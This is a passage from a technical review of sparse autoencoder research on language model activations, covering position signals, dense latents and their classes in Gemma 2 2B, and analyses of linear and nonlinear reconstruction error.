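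### Subtracting the mean at each position

A more direct way to measure the effect of position is to remove it before training. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

x(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the overall mean, pos(t) is the mean activation at position t across all texts minus μ, ctx(c) is the mean activation of text c minus μ, and resid(c, t) is the remainder. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split, with one vector for position and another for content.

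One could subtract μ and pos(t) from the activations before training an SAE on them, then add both back when decoding. This would not increase L0. For Gemma 2 9B and texts of 1,024 tokens, it would require storing about 3.7 million numbers, while an SAE with 131,000 latents has about 940 million weights.

How much this could help depends mainly on how much of the variance pos(t) accounts for. Suppose it accounts for 5%, and an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in both the position signal and everything else. Removing the position signal would lower the FVU from 0.20 to 0.19. It would also free the latents that had represented position to represent other features, which could lower the FVU further.

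No published study appears to have trained an SAE this way. The closest experiment is one in which Delisle and Tan edited the model's activations along the first principal component. They replaced each token's coefficient either with the overall average or with the average at the same position, and measured the next-token loss:

| Model | Original activations | Overall average | Average at the same position |
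|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, position alone predicts this coefficient well enough to preserve the model's predictions. The main reason is probably the spike on the first token, at least in Llama, where leaving out the first position cuts the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share stays at 99.7% without the first position, so large values must also occur at other positions, which vary from text to text.

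Subtracting the mean at each position would therefore remove much of the massive activation in some models, along with the smooth position signal, so measuring the smooth signal would require leaving out the first token. The subtraction would not remove the sentence and paragraph signals that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found, because full stops and newlines fall at different positions in different texts. Removing those signals would require a separate average for each distance from the last full stop or paragraph break.

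## Frequently firing latents: training artefacts or real features

The position latents in Gemma 2 2B are among the dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers at first thought dense latents were a by-product of SAE training. If that were right, better training could remove them without making reconstruction worse, and sparse features could use their slots. But if they represent something in the activations, an SAE without them would leave that part out of its reconstruction.

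### How many latents are dense

Dense latents are rare in large dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 among 131,000 latents in Gemma 2 9B, counting a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of them than Gated SAEs, and the sparsest SAEs had hardly any. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many dense latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0.

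Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly at Anthropic made a similar comparison in June 2024:

| SAE | L0 | Latents with density above 0.01 | Latents with density above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

They concluded that both newer designs have more dense latents than the standard one. The Gated SAE has more latents with a firing frequency above 0.001, but not more above 0.01.

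The number of dense latents also depends on how strict the sparsity constraint is. If two opposite latents represent a direction with a normally distributed coefficient, each fires on more than 10% of tokens only when its threshold is below 1.28 standard deviations. A looser constraint lowers the threshold, so weaker directions produce dense latents too. Neither latent in such a pair can fire on more than half of all tokens, which fits the range of 10% to 50% that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues give for dense latents.

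Dense latents make up a larger share of smaller dictionaries. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report percentages for individual types of dense latent in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, which imply a total of roughly 100 to 125 among 16,384 latents. That is about 0.7% of the dictionary, but each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to L0.

### Why they looked like noise

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's researchers had often assumed that frequently firing latents were uninterpretable noise. Cunningham and Conerly found dozens of latents with a density above 0.1 in a TopK SAE with k = 100, and most of them seemed to have no clear meaning. They were less worried about an SAE with k = 20 and 256,000 latents, and recommended training sparser SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same pattern in JumpReLU SAEs, where dense latents tended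 to be less interpretable than others but became more interpretable as L0 fell. The underlying directions could still be meaningful, because a lower threshold lets through more small values, which may come from overlapping features.

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small by hand. Besides the position latents, they found one with a density of about 20% that responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation. Most randomly chosen activations of this latent seemed unrelated to repetition. But the same few dense latents appeared in SAEs with different sizes and training settings, which would be surprising if they were random noise.

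Standard interpretability scores barely reflect the quality of dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that these scores average over randomly chosen latents, so a few bad latents that fire constantly hardly affect them. In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 1,000 latents from each SAE. With fewer than 0.06% of latents dense, such a sample contains less than one dense latent on average. But 80 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens would make up 16 of the active latents on a typical token, a fifth of the total if L0 is 80. Smith and colleagues therefore explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

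An automatic explanation score doesn't prove whether a latent is noise or a real feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a control with SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of their latents reappeared reliably when the researchers repeated the training, but automatic explanations could still score well.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested directly whether training or the activations cause dense latents. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. They then took the subspace spanned by its dense latents and removed that part of every activation:

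x′ = x − Px

where P projects a vector onto the subspace. Finally, they trained a new SAE on x′. For comparison, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another SAE on the result. They ran the whole experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still had many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, a new set should have formed in the remaining directions. Longer training didn't remove the dense latents. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps in this experiment's SAEs.

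This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses each of them as a feature, because activations can vary along a direction on every token even if no single feature corresponds to that direction. Suppose 2,000 sparse features each occur on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10, and each has a cosine similarity of either 0.1 or −0.1 with some direction w. About 20 of them are present on a typical token, and each adds 1 or −1 along w. If the two signs are equally common, the total is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 4.5. An SAE that lacks latents for most of these features could lower its error by placing two dense latents along w. Removing w would then make both latents disappear, even though the model has no dense feature along w.

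The test also cannot rule out one kind of artefact. Setting the subspace to zero removes the average activation along it as well as the variation, so it would also eliminate latents that only supply a constant offset, which the decoder bias could supply instead. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, so some of them may play this role. Replacing the subspace with its average instead of zero would distinguish these latents from those that track variation, because only the offset latents would then be expected to reappear.

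Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report the densities of the latents in their retrained SAEs but not the SAEs' reconstruction error. Their experiment is therefore evidence for a cause of dense latents, but it doesn't show how much error dense directions produce.

### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i it is

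sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder vector and d its decoder vector. If another latent has both vectors pointing the opposite way, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 score above 0.9. If the angle between the two latents' encoder vectors is the same as the angle between their decoder vectors, a score above 0.9 requires that angle to be at least about 162 degrees. The researchers found the same trend in one TopK SAE each for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU SAEs from two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

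A pair of opposing latents can cover the positive and negative values of one direction. Gao and colleagues had proposed a different explanation for the pairs they found in GPT-2 small. In their examples, the less dense latent never seemed interpretable, and they conjectured that it cancels mistaken activations of the denser one. This would require both latents to fire on the same tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired latents never fire together, which favours the first explanation, at least for the SAEs in that paper.

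Pairing also makes it unlikely that most dense latents merely supply the offset, since a constant has only one sign. But pairing doesn't distinguish real dense features from mixtures of sparse ones. In the example with 2,000 features, the sum along w is negative as often as positive, so the mixture would also need a pair.

### The same subspace in different directions

The workshop paper also compared SAEs trained with different random seeds. The dense latents spanned nearly the same subspace each time, but the individual latents differed.

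The sparsity constraint does not always determine which directions dense latents learn. Suppose the activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with independent, normally distributed coefficients that each have a standard deviation of 1. With a hard threshold of 1, two antipodal pairs of latents along these directions add 0.63 to L0 and leave 20% of the variance unexplained. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees within the plane changes neither number, because the distribution is the same in every direction, so the training loss does not favour the original directions.

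Suppose instead that the plane contains two sparse features, each present on 1% of tokens with a strength of 3. Latents aligned with them add 0.02 to L0. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, two must fire whenever one feature is present, so they add about 0.04. Training therefore favours the true directions of sparse features much more strongly than those of dense ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, published in June 2026, found a similar effect in a different group of latents. It compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The latents that rarely reappeared still spanned a similar subspace from run to run.

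The same effect appeared in an experiment with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and latents for them had about a 25% chance of reappearing.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly fired rarely, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Given that average, fewer than 30 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents could have had a density above 0.1. The 2026 study therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't replicate the workshop result for dense latents.

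If the directions are partly arbitrary, each dense latent may not have a separate meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some position latents, for example, mix distance from the last full stop with distance from the last line break.

### Classes of dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then looked for signals that dense latents might represent. They used the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope with 16,384 latents, across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, and devised an automatic test for each class:

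| Class | What the latents seem to track | Cut-off for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Which of two subjects the text is currently about | More than 75% of steering flips in the right direction |
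| Near-nullspace | Directions that barely affect token scores directly | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length |
| Initial letter | The first letter of possible next tokens | At least 90% of 100 tokens share an initial character |
| First principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers don't claim the tests are perfect. A few latents passed two tests, and the researchers assigned each of these to the class whose test they trusted more.

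### Word types and current topics

In the early layers, many dense latents fire depending on the type of word. The researchers recorded which latents fired on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical labels. They then measured how well a token's label predicts whether a latent fires.

Single categories such as verbs, articles or prepositions didn't predict well whether a dense latent would fire. A combined category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents. For a yes-or-no predictor, AUC is the average of two success rates. An AUC of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens on which it doesn't fire are not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Word type therefore explains much of when these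 latents fire, but they also fire on many tokens for other reasons. In one pair from layer 2, one latent fired on words rich in meaning, while its partner fired on words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns.

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often changes when the subject changes. They respond to different subjects in different texts. In one text, for example, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

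To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave Gemma texts of at least 400 tokens and collected phrases on which each latent in a pair fired. They had the model continue each text three times, once unchanged and once steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and added one latent's direction at twice its previous strength in that text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or answered that this was unclear.

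A flip is a case where steering changed the verdict, and it is correct if the new verdict matches the direction of steering. If steering had no systematic effect, about half of all flips should be correct. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of flips were correct, and for one in layer 12, 76.5% were. These directions therefore influence the subject of the continuation.

The judge's verdicts also depended on whether the example phrases came from the same text or from other texts. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, 2% to 5% of verdicts were unclear with phrases from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% with phrases from other texts. This fits the idea that such a direction works like a temporary label that the model attaches to whatever the current subject is.

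Part of this gap would probably appear for any direction, though, because a continuation resembles phrases from its own text more than phrases from unrelated text. Running the same comparison on sparse latents or random directions would show how much of the gap is generic. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues accept that the latents might instead represent one general property too abstract for the judge to recognise.

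### Prediction confidence and initial letters

Near the end of the network, dense latents are more closely tied to the model's output. The output matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The directions that hardly change these scores form the matrix's near-nullspace, which Cancedda linked to attention sinks.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies in the ten directions with the weakest effect on the scores. In layer 25, 99.6% of latents had less than 0.2 of their encoder's length there. Of the rest, 75% were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all those in the layer. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have about 0.07 of its length in ten given directions, so 0.2 is well above chance. But 0.2 of the length is only 4% of the squared length, so a latent can belong to this class and still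 read mostly from other directions.

A component that doesn't affect the scores directly can still make the model less certain, because the model normalises the final activation before applying the output matrix. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has a length of 3, and three candidate tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The first token has a probability of 87%. Adding a near-nullspace component of length 4 at right angles increases the total length to 5. After normalisation, the part that affects the scores is 3/5 as long as it would be without the added component, so the scores become 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 72%.

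To test whether Gemma works this way, the researchers selected latents with more than 0.3 of their encoder's length in the near-nullspace. For each one, they replaced the activation's component along the latent's decoder vector with the decoder bias's component along that vector. They then measured the change in output entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Some of these latents changed entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen ones did.

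Ablating latent 14325 had the strongest effect. It lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed. The combined activity of this latent and its antipodal partner also correlated strongly with the model's entropy on ordinary text. This is the best-supported account of any class, because the researchers tested the proposed mechanism as well as the correlation. But it covers only some near-nullspace latents. Others had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers speculate that those may track attention sinks.

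Another class of latents in layer 25 raises or lowers the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. To find these latents, the researchers multiplied each decoder vector by the output matrix and looked at the 100 tokens it promoted most and the 100 it suppressed most. In 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens in one of these lists shared an initial character. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. Others covered longer beginnings, such as "br" or "sl", and fired much less often, with densities of about 0.006 in the published examples.

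The published examples of dense letter latents, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, have densities between 0.11 and 0.16, which add up to 0.99. If each fired only before tokens starting with its letter, these seven letters would have to begin nearly every token in the text, so the latents must also fire at other times. They may fire when their letter is one of several that could come next, or when the model is suppressing it. They are therefore more like adjustments to the output than detectors of a fact about the text, and similar latents are dense only in the final layer.

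### Dense latents and the directions of greatest variance

A simpler explanation would be that dense latents just represent the directions along which activations vary most. The hard-threshold loss gives a reason to expect this. Each direction adds at most λ to the loss on any token, so its average contribution rises more and more slowly as its variance increases. If the coefficients are normally distributed, the total loss is therefore lowest when the latents line up with the principal components. With variances of 3.5 and 0.5 along two components and λ = 1, the average loss per token is 1.09 for latents along the components and 1.28 for latents at 45 degrees to them.

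Most of Gemma's dense latents don't follow this pattern. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a companion workshop paper, reports that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. In the full study, however, one antipodal pair covered most of the first principal component, while the other dense latents had little of their length even in the span of the top five. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the pair nor added many similar latents.

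This is evidence against the view that dense latents merely copy the directions of greatest variance, but it isn't conclusive, because the calculation assumes that sparse features contribute no variance, and in real activations they do. The latents aligned with the first component also had no obvious meaning, so we can't tell what a latent represents from its membership in this class, only where it points.

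### Changes from layer to layer

The share of dense latents is stable through most layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two, where the letter and near-nullspace latents appear. In the first five layers, it occasionally jumps when the threshold for counting a latent as dense is 0.05 or 0.1, mostly because of latents related to word type. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues attribute these jumps to chance differences between SAE training runs, since they don't appear at thresholds of 0.2 or 0.3. So even on their account, training affects which latents count as dense.

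To compare the directions across layers, the researchers took the subspace spanned by each layer's latents with a density above 0.2. They then measured the angles between the subspaces of every pair of layers, from 0 degrees for complete overlap to 90 degrees for orthogonal subspaces. The layers fell into three groups. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents were close to 90 degrees apart across all layers.

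The dense subspace persists from layer 10 to layer 22, as we would expect if the model writes a few signals into the residual stream once and keeps reading them. Gemma Scope trained a separate SAE for each layer, so this persistence also suggests that the SAEs found something shared. If dense latents were accidents of training, separate SAEs would be unlikely to place them in the same subspace.

### Dense features in a cross-layer transcoder

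At Anthropic, Brian Chen and Josh Batson inspected the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later ones.

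Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features. Several concern punctuation or grammar, including features for commas, newlines and places where a sentence or clause could end. Anthropic describes the update as preliminary, and Chen and Batson report no experiments that test these interpretations. They were surprised to find any interpretable dense features, because a dictionary of this size has plenty of room to split a general feature into many narrower ones.

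The ten features didn't form antipodal pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings marked likely and unlikely places to end a sentence, and their similarity was only −0.14.

This doesn't conflict with the results for SAEs, because an SAE has to reconstruct every direction of the activation, including both signs of any direction that varies, while a transcoder only has to predict what the feed-forward blocks add. A transcoder can ignore a dense signal in the residual stream if it doesn't affect any block's output. Chen and Batson likewise see no reason why opposite representations in an SAE should correspond to opposite transformations in a transcoder.

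In both studies, some of the densest features relate to word type and sentence structure. One study examined SAEs trained on Gemma and the other a transcoder trained on Claude, so the models, dictionary types and sizes all differ. Ten features with informal labels are too few to show that other models have the same classes.

### What remains unexplained

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents they studied. The near-nullspace and letter classes alone account for up to 60% of those in layer 25, depending on how much the two classes overlap, so the explained share is probably lower in many other layers. A latent that passes a test isn't necessarily fully explained either, because one that scores just above the cut-off may vary mostly for some other reason.

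They hypothesise that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but know of no reliable way to distinguish these from true dense features. Enlarging the dictionary might help. A mixture should become less necessary once the SAE has enough latents to represent the underlying sparse features separately, while a true dense feature should remain. Anthropic's dictionary of 30 million still contains dense features, but this is only weak evidence that they are real, because nobody has compared the same features across several dictionary sizes.

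The evidence is also uneven across models. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found antipodal pairs in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, but they ran the retraining test only on layer 25 of Gemma, which has unusually many dense latents tied to the output. They tested the classes almost entirely on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the retraining test on another model, or on a middle layer, where dense latents seem to represent content instead of adjustments to the output.

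## How much of the measured error can be traced to dense directions

Dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations, but this doesn't show how much of the SAE error comes from dense directions. Engels and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of that error, splitting it into linear and nonlinear parts. Dense directions that the autoencoder drops should add to the linear part, but so should sparse features it hasn't learned, so it is hard to tell how much of the linear part comes from dense directions.

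### The data and what they exclude

Engels and colleagues studied 329 public SAEs from Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They kept only the tokens after position 200, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression to 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. Each activation has fewer than 5,000 coordinates, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

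This design excludes several components described in earlier sections. Leaving out the first 200 tokens removes the spike on the first token and the rapid changes in position signals near the start of a text, so neither can cause the error in this data. The design also excludes the offset, because each regression includes a constant term and its R², the share of variance it explains, is not affected by anything that is the same on every token.

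Some dense signals remain late in a text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 2B that track distance from the last full stop or paragraph break, and these vary as much there as they do earlier. Attention sinks on delimiters could also remain in models that form such sinks throughout a text.

### Predicting the size of the error

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

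‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

Here a is a single vector, so the prediction depends on one direction in the activation. This prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared error length, with lower scores in the first few and last few layers. Token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's own prediction loss were all significantly worse predictors, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

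Engels and colleagues explain this result by supposing that the error consists mostly of sparse features that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose each missing feature is either absent or present with strength s, and all the features are at right angles to each other. A feature that is present adds s² to the error's squared length. If a includes s times that feature's direction, then a·x also rises by s², and the prediction is exact.

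The argument assumes that feature strengths are never negative, but the coefficient c of a dense direction is usually negative on some inputs. Coefficients of c and −c lengthen the error equally, so if they are equally likely, c² has no linear relationship with c. The regression then cannot predict that part of the error's length from the direction itself.

Even so, a high score doesn't rule out a large dense component. Suppose an SAE misses 222 sparse features, each present on 1% of tokens with a strength of 3, and also misses 20 dense directions whose coefficients are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each group adds an average of 20 to the squared error, but the sparse group's contribution varies more from token to token, with a standard deviation of about 13 compared with 6 for the dense group. The regression would explain about 82% of the variance in squared length,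 although half of the average squared error came from dense directions.

### Predicting the error itself

The second regression predicts the whole error vector:

e ≈ Bx + constant

B is now a square matrix, with about 12.8 million entries for Gemma 2 9B. The linear error is Bx, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, e − Bx. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. These figures are averages that weight every coordinate equally, so a few coordinates with very high variance cannot dominate them. The explained share fell as dictionaries grew and as L0 rose.

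To see how much of the activation neither the SAE nor the regression can explain, Engels and colleagues added the predicted error to the reconstruction:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

This is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the share was roughly constant across dictionary sizes at a fixed L0, and it fell when L0 rose. In the other layers examined, it also fell somewhat as dictionary size grew, but those layers have too few SAEs to confirm this.

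For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a total FVU of 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents, and a constant nonlinear FVU of 0.122. The difference between the two is the linear error:

| Latents | Total FVU | Nonlinear | Linear | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 51% |
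| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 34% |

These values come from the fitted curves. For the SAE with 16,384 latents, Engels and colleagues describe the two parts as about equal, so the linear share in the first row may be somewhat too high.

The 0.064 in the last row is the closest thing in the literature to an estimate of how much error dense structure causes. It is the linear error that would remain however large the dictionary became, so it can't come from features that lack a latent only because the dictionary is too small. It would make up about a third of the scaling law's constant term and about a quarter of the error at 131,072 latents. But it depends on extrapolating a curve beyond the largest SAE, and a slightly different exponent would change it. The linear error at about a million latents, roughly 0.10, doesn't depend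 on that extrapolation and is an upper limit on how much linear error dense directions could cause in that SAE.

### Large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of seven sizes token by token, using dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error by one fixed number and checked how well the result predicted the larger SAE's squared error. The predictions were good for every pair, and best when the two sizes were close. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are therefore mostly the ones a large SAE reconstructs badly too.

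The linear part of each token's error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same. Adding the length of the nonlinear error as a second predictor lowered the unexplained variance in the larger SAE's error by up to 5%. This supports the idea that the nonlinear part persists from one dictionary size to the next, but the improvement is small.

Thresholding a dense direction would produce the same pattern. If a token's coefficient on that direction lies just below the threshold, both SAEs drop it, and extra latents don't recover it. But a token with unusually many sparse features would also be hard for every SAE with the same L0 to reconstruct, so the comparison doesn't favour either explanation.

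### Do the two parts differ?

If the linear error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues split the error of an SAE with 16,384 latents into linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict where the latent fires. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear error.

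Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is large. Because B acts on the whole activation, the linear error Bx also contains weakened copies of features that the SAE had already learned, and some of the interpretable latents may represent those. If dropped dense directions made up much of the linear error, an SAE trained on that error alone should learn many dense latents. Engels and colleagues report reconstruction and interpretability for these SAEs, but not the density of their latents, which would have been more informative about dense directions.

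They also applied the first regression, which predicts squared length, to each part separately. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error, which they took as a sign that it contains fewer unlearned features. The length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable. They found this reassuring for the view that activations are sums of features, but an offset would have a similar effect. If x = μ + δ, then

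‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·δ + ‖δ‖²

and the middle term is linear in x. If δ is pure Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, the regression explains 2γ²/(2γ² + 1) of the variance in ‖x‖², where γ is the ratio of the offset's length to the size of the variation. With γ = 3, this is 95%, without any features at all.

Both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, and the linear part perhaps slightly more.

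### Better encoding barely changes the nonlinear part

Some of the nonlinear error might come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects latents one at a time and readjusts their values. It used the same number of latents on each token as the original SAE. The total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU barely changed.

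The encoder therefore seems to cause little of the nonlinear error, although gradient pursuit is a greedy method and doesn't always find the best combination of latents. The remaining causes are the dictionary and the limit on active latents, which affects dense directions no matter how good the encoder is.

SAEs trained on other parts of the model reduced the nonlinear error more. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of one attention block and one feed-forward block. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on these components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Some of what a residual-stream SAE misses is thus easier to represent where the model writes it. Engels and colleagues don't say whether the predicted part of the error is sparse or dense.

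### A model of the error with a dense component

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose a model in which an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here yᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ its strength. They assume that the SAE learns the most common features, imperfectly, and none of the dense remainder. Its error then has three parts:

e = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + features not yet learned

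Introduced(x) is the error that the SAE makes on features it has learned. Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict it. They conclude that the linear error probably consists mostly of unlearned sparse features and Dense(x), and the nonlinear error mostly of Introduced(x). In their model, only dictionary size separates the unlearned features from Dense(x), because unlearned features should disappear as the dictionary grows.

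Dense(x) is narrower in one respect than "dense" as used elsewhere in this literature. It means anything that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as Gaussian noise, so a single direction that tracks sentence position would not qualify. But if such a direction is too weak to activate its latents, it leaves linear error that doesn't shrink with dictionary size, and this method would count that error as Dense(x).

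Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations built from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that they knew every feature. They masked some latents to imitate a smaller dictionary. They also added Gaussian noise to the activations to stand in for Dense(x), and noise to the reconstructions to stand in for Introduced(x). The method separated the two well on this data. The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the activation noise and 0.10 with the reconstruction noise. The estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.14 with the activation noise and 0.90 with the reconstruction noise.

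It failed on a second data set, where each activation was a sum of about 100 vectors drawn from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the nonlinear error varied with the share of features masked. It was highest when that share was moderate and lower at both extremes.

A short calculation reproduces this curve. Suppose the SAE misses features that make up a share u of the variance and reconstructs all the others perfectly. Suppose also that both groups are independent and spread evenly over all directions. A linear map cannot tell the groups apart by direction, so the best it can do is predict that the error is u·x. This leaves

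FVU_nonlinear = u(1 − u)

which is zero when the SAE misses nothing or everything and peaks at 0.25 halfway between. Missing sparse features can therefore leave nonlinear error if they overlap with learned ones. The linear share of the error is u.

Real errors are more linear than the calculation predicts. With 131,072 latents, the SAEs in the table leave about 25% of the variance unexplained, so about 25% of their error should be linear, but the fitted curves give about 51%. The missing content must be concentrated in directions that the SAE reconstructs unusually badly. Engels and colleagues similarly suggest that there are large linear subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn. Weak dense directions that rarely reach the threshold would fit this description, as would a group of rare sparse features in a subspace that few other features use.

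### Dense directions can leave nonlinear error too

Neither artificial test included a small number of strong dense directions with their own latents. According to the thresholding calculation, such directions would leave mostly nonlinear error.

Suppose directions with a standard deviation equal to the threshold accounted for 30% of an activation's variance. With 20% of their variance left unexplained, they would contribute 0.06 to the total FVU, of which about 0.012 would be linear and 0.048 nonlinear. That would be well over a third of the 0.122 measured in Gemma 2 9B. The 30% is an assumed figure, but the example shows why the linear error alone may understate the role of dense directions.

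The nonlinear error also changes as it would if thresholding caused it. Once an SAE has a pair of latents for a direction, the error in that direction stays constant as the dictionary grows, because the added latents represent other directions. Raising L0 lowers the threshold and reduces the error. Engels and colleagues found both patterns in the two middle layers. But a limit on active latents would affect overlapping sparse features in a similar way, so this is only circumstantial evidence.

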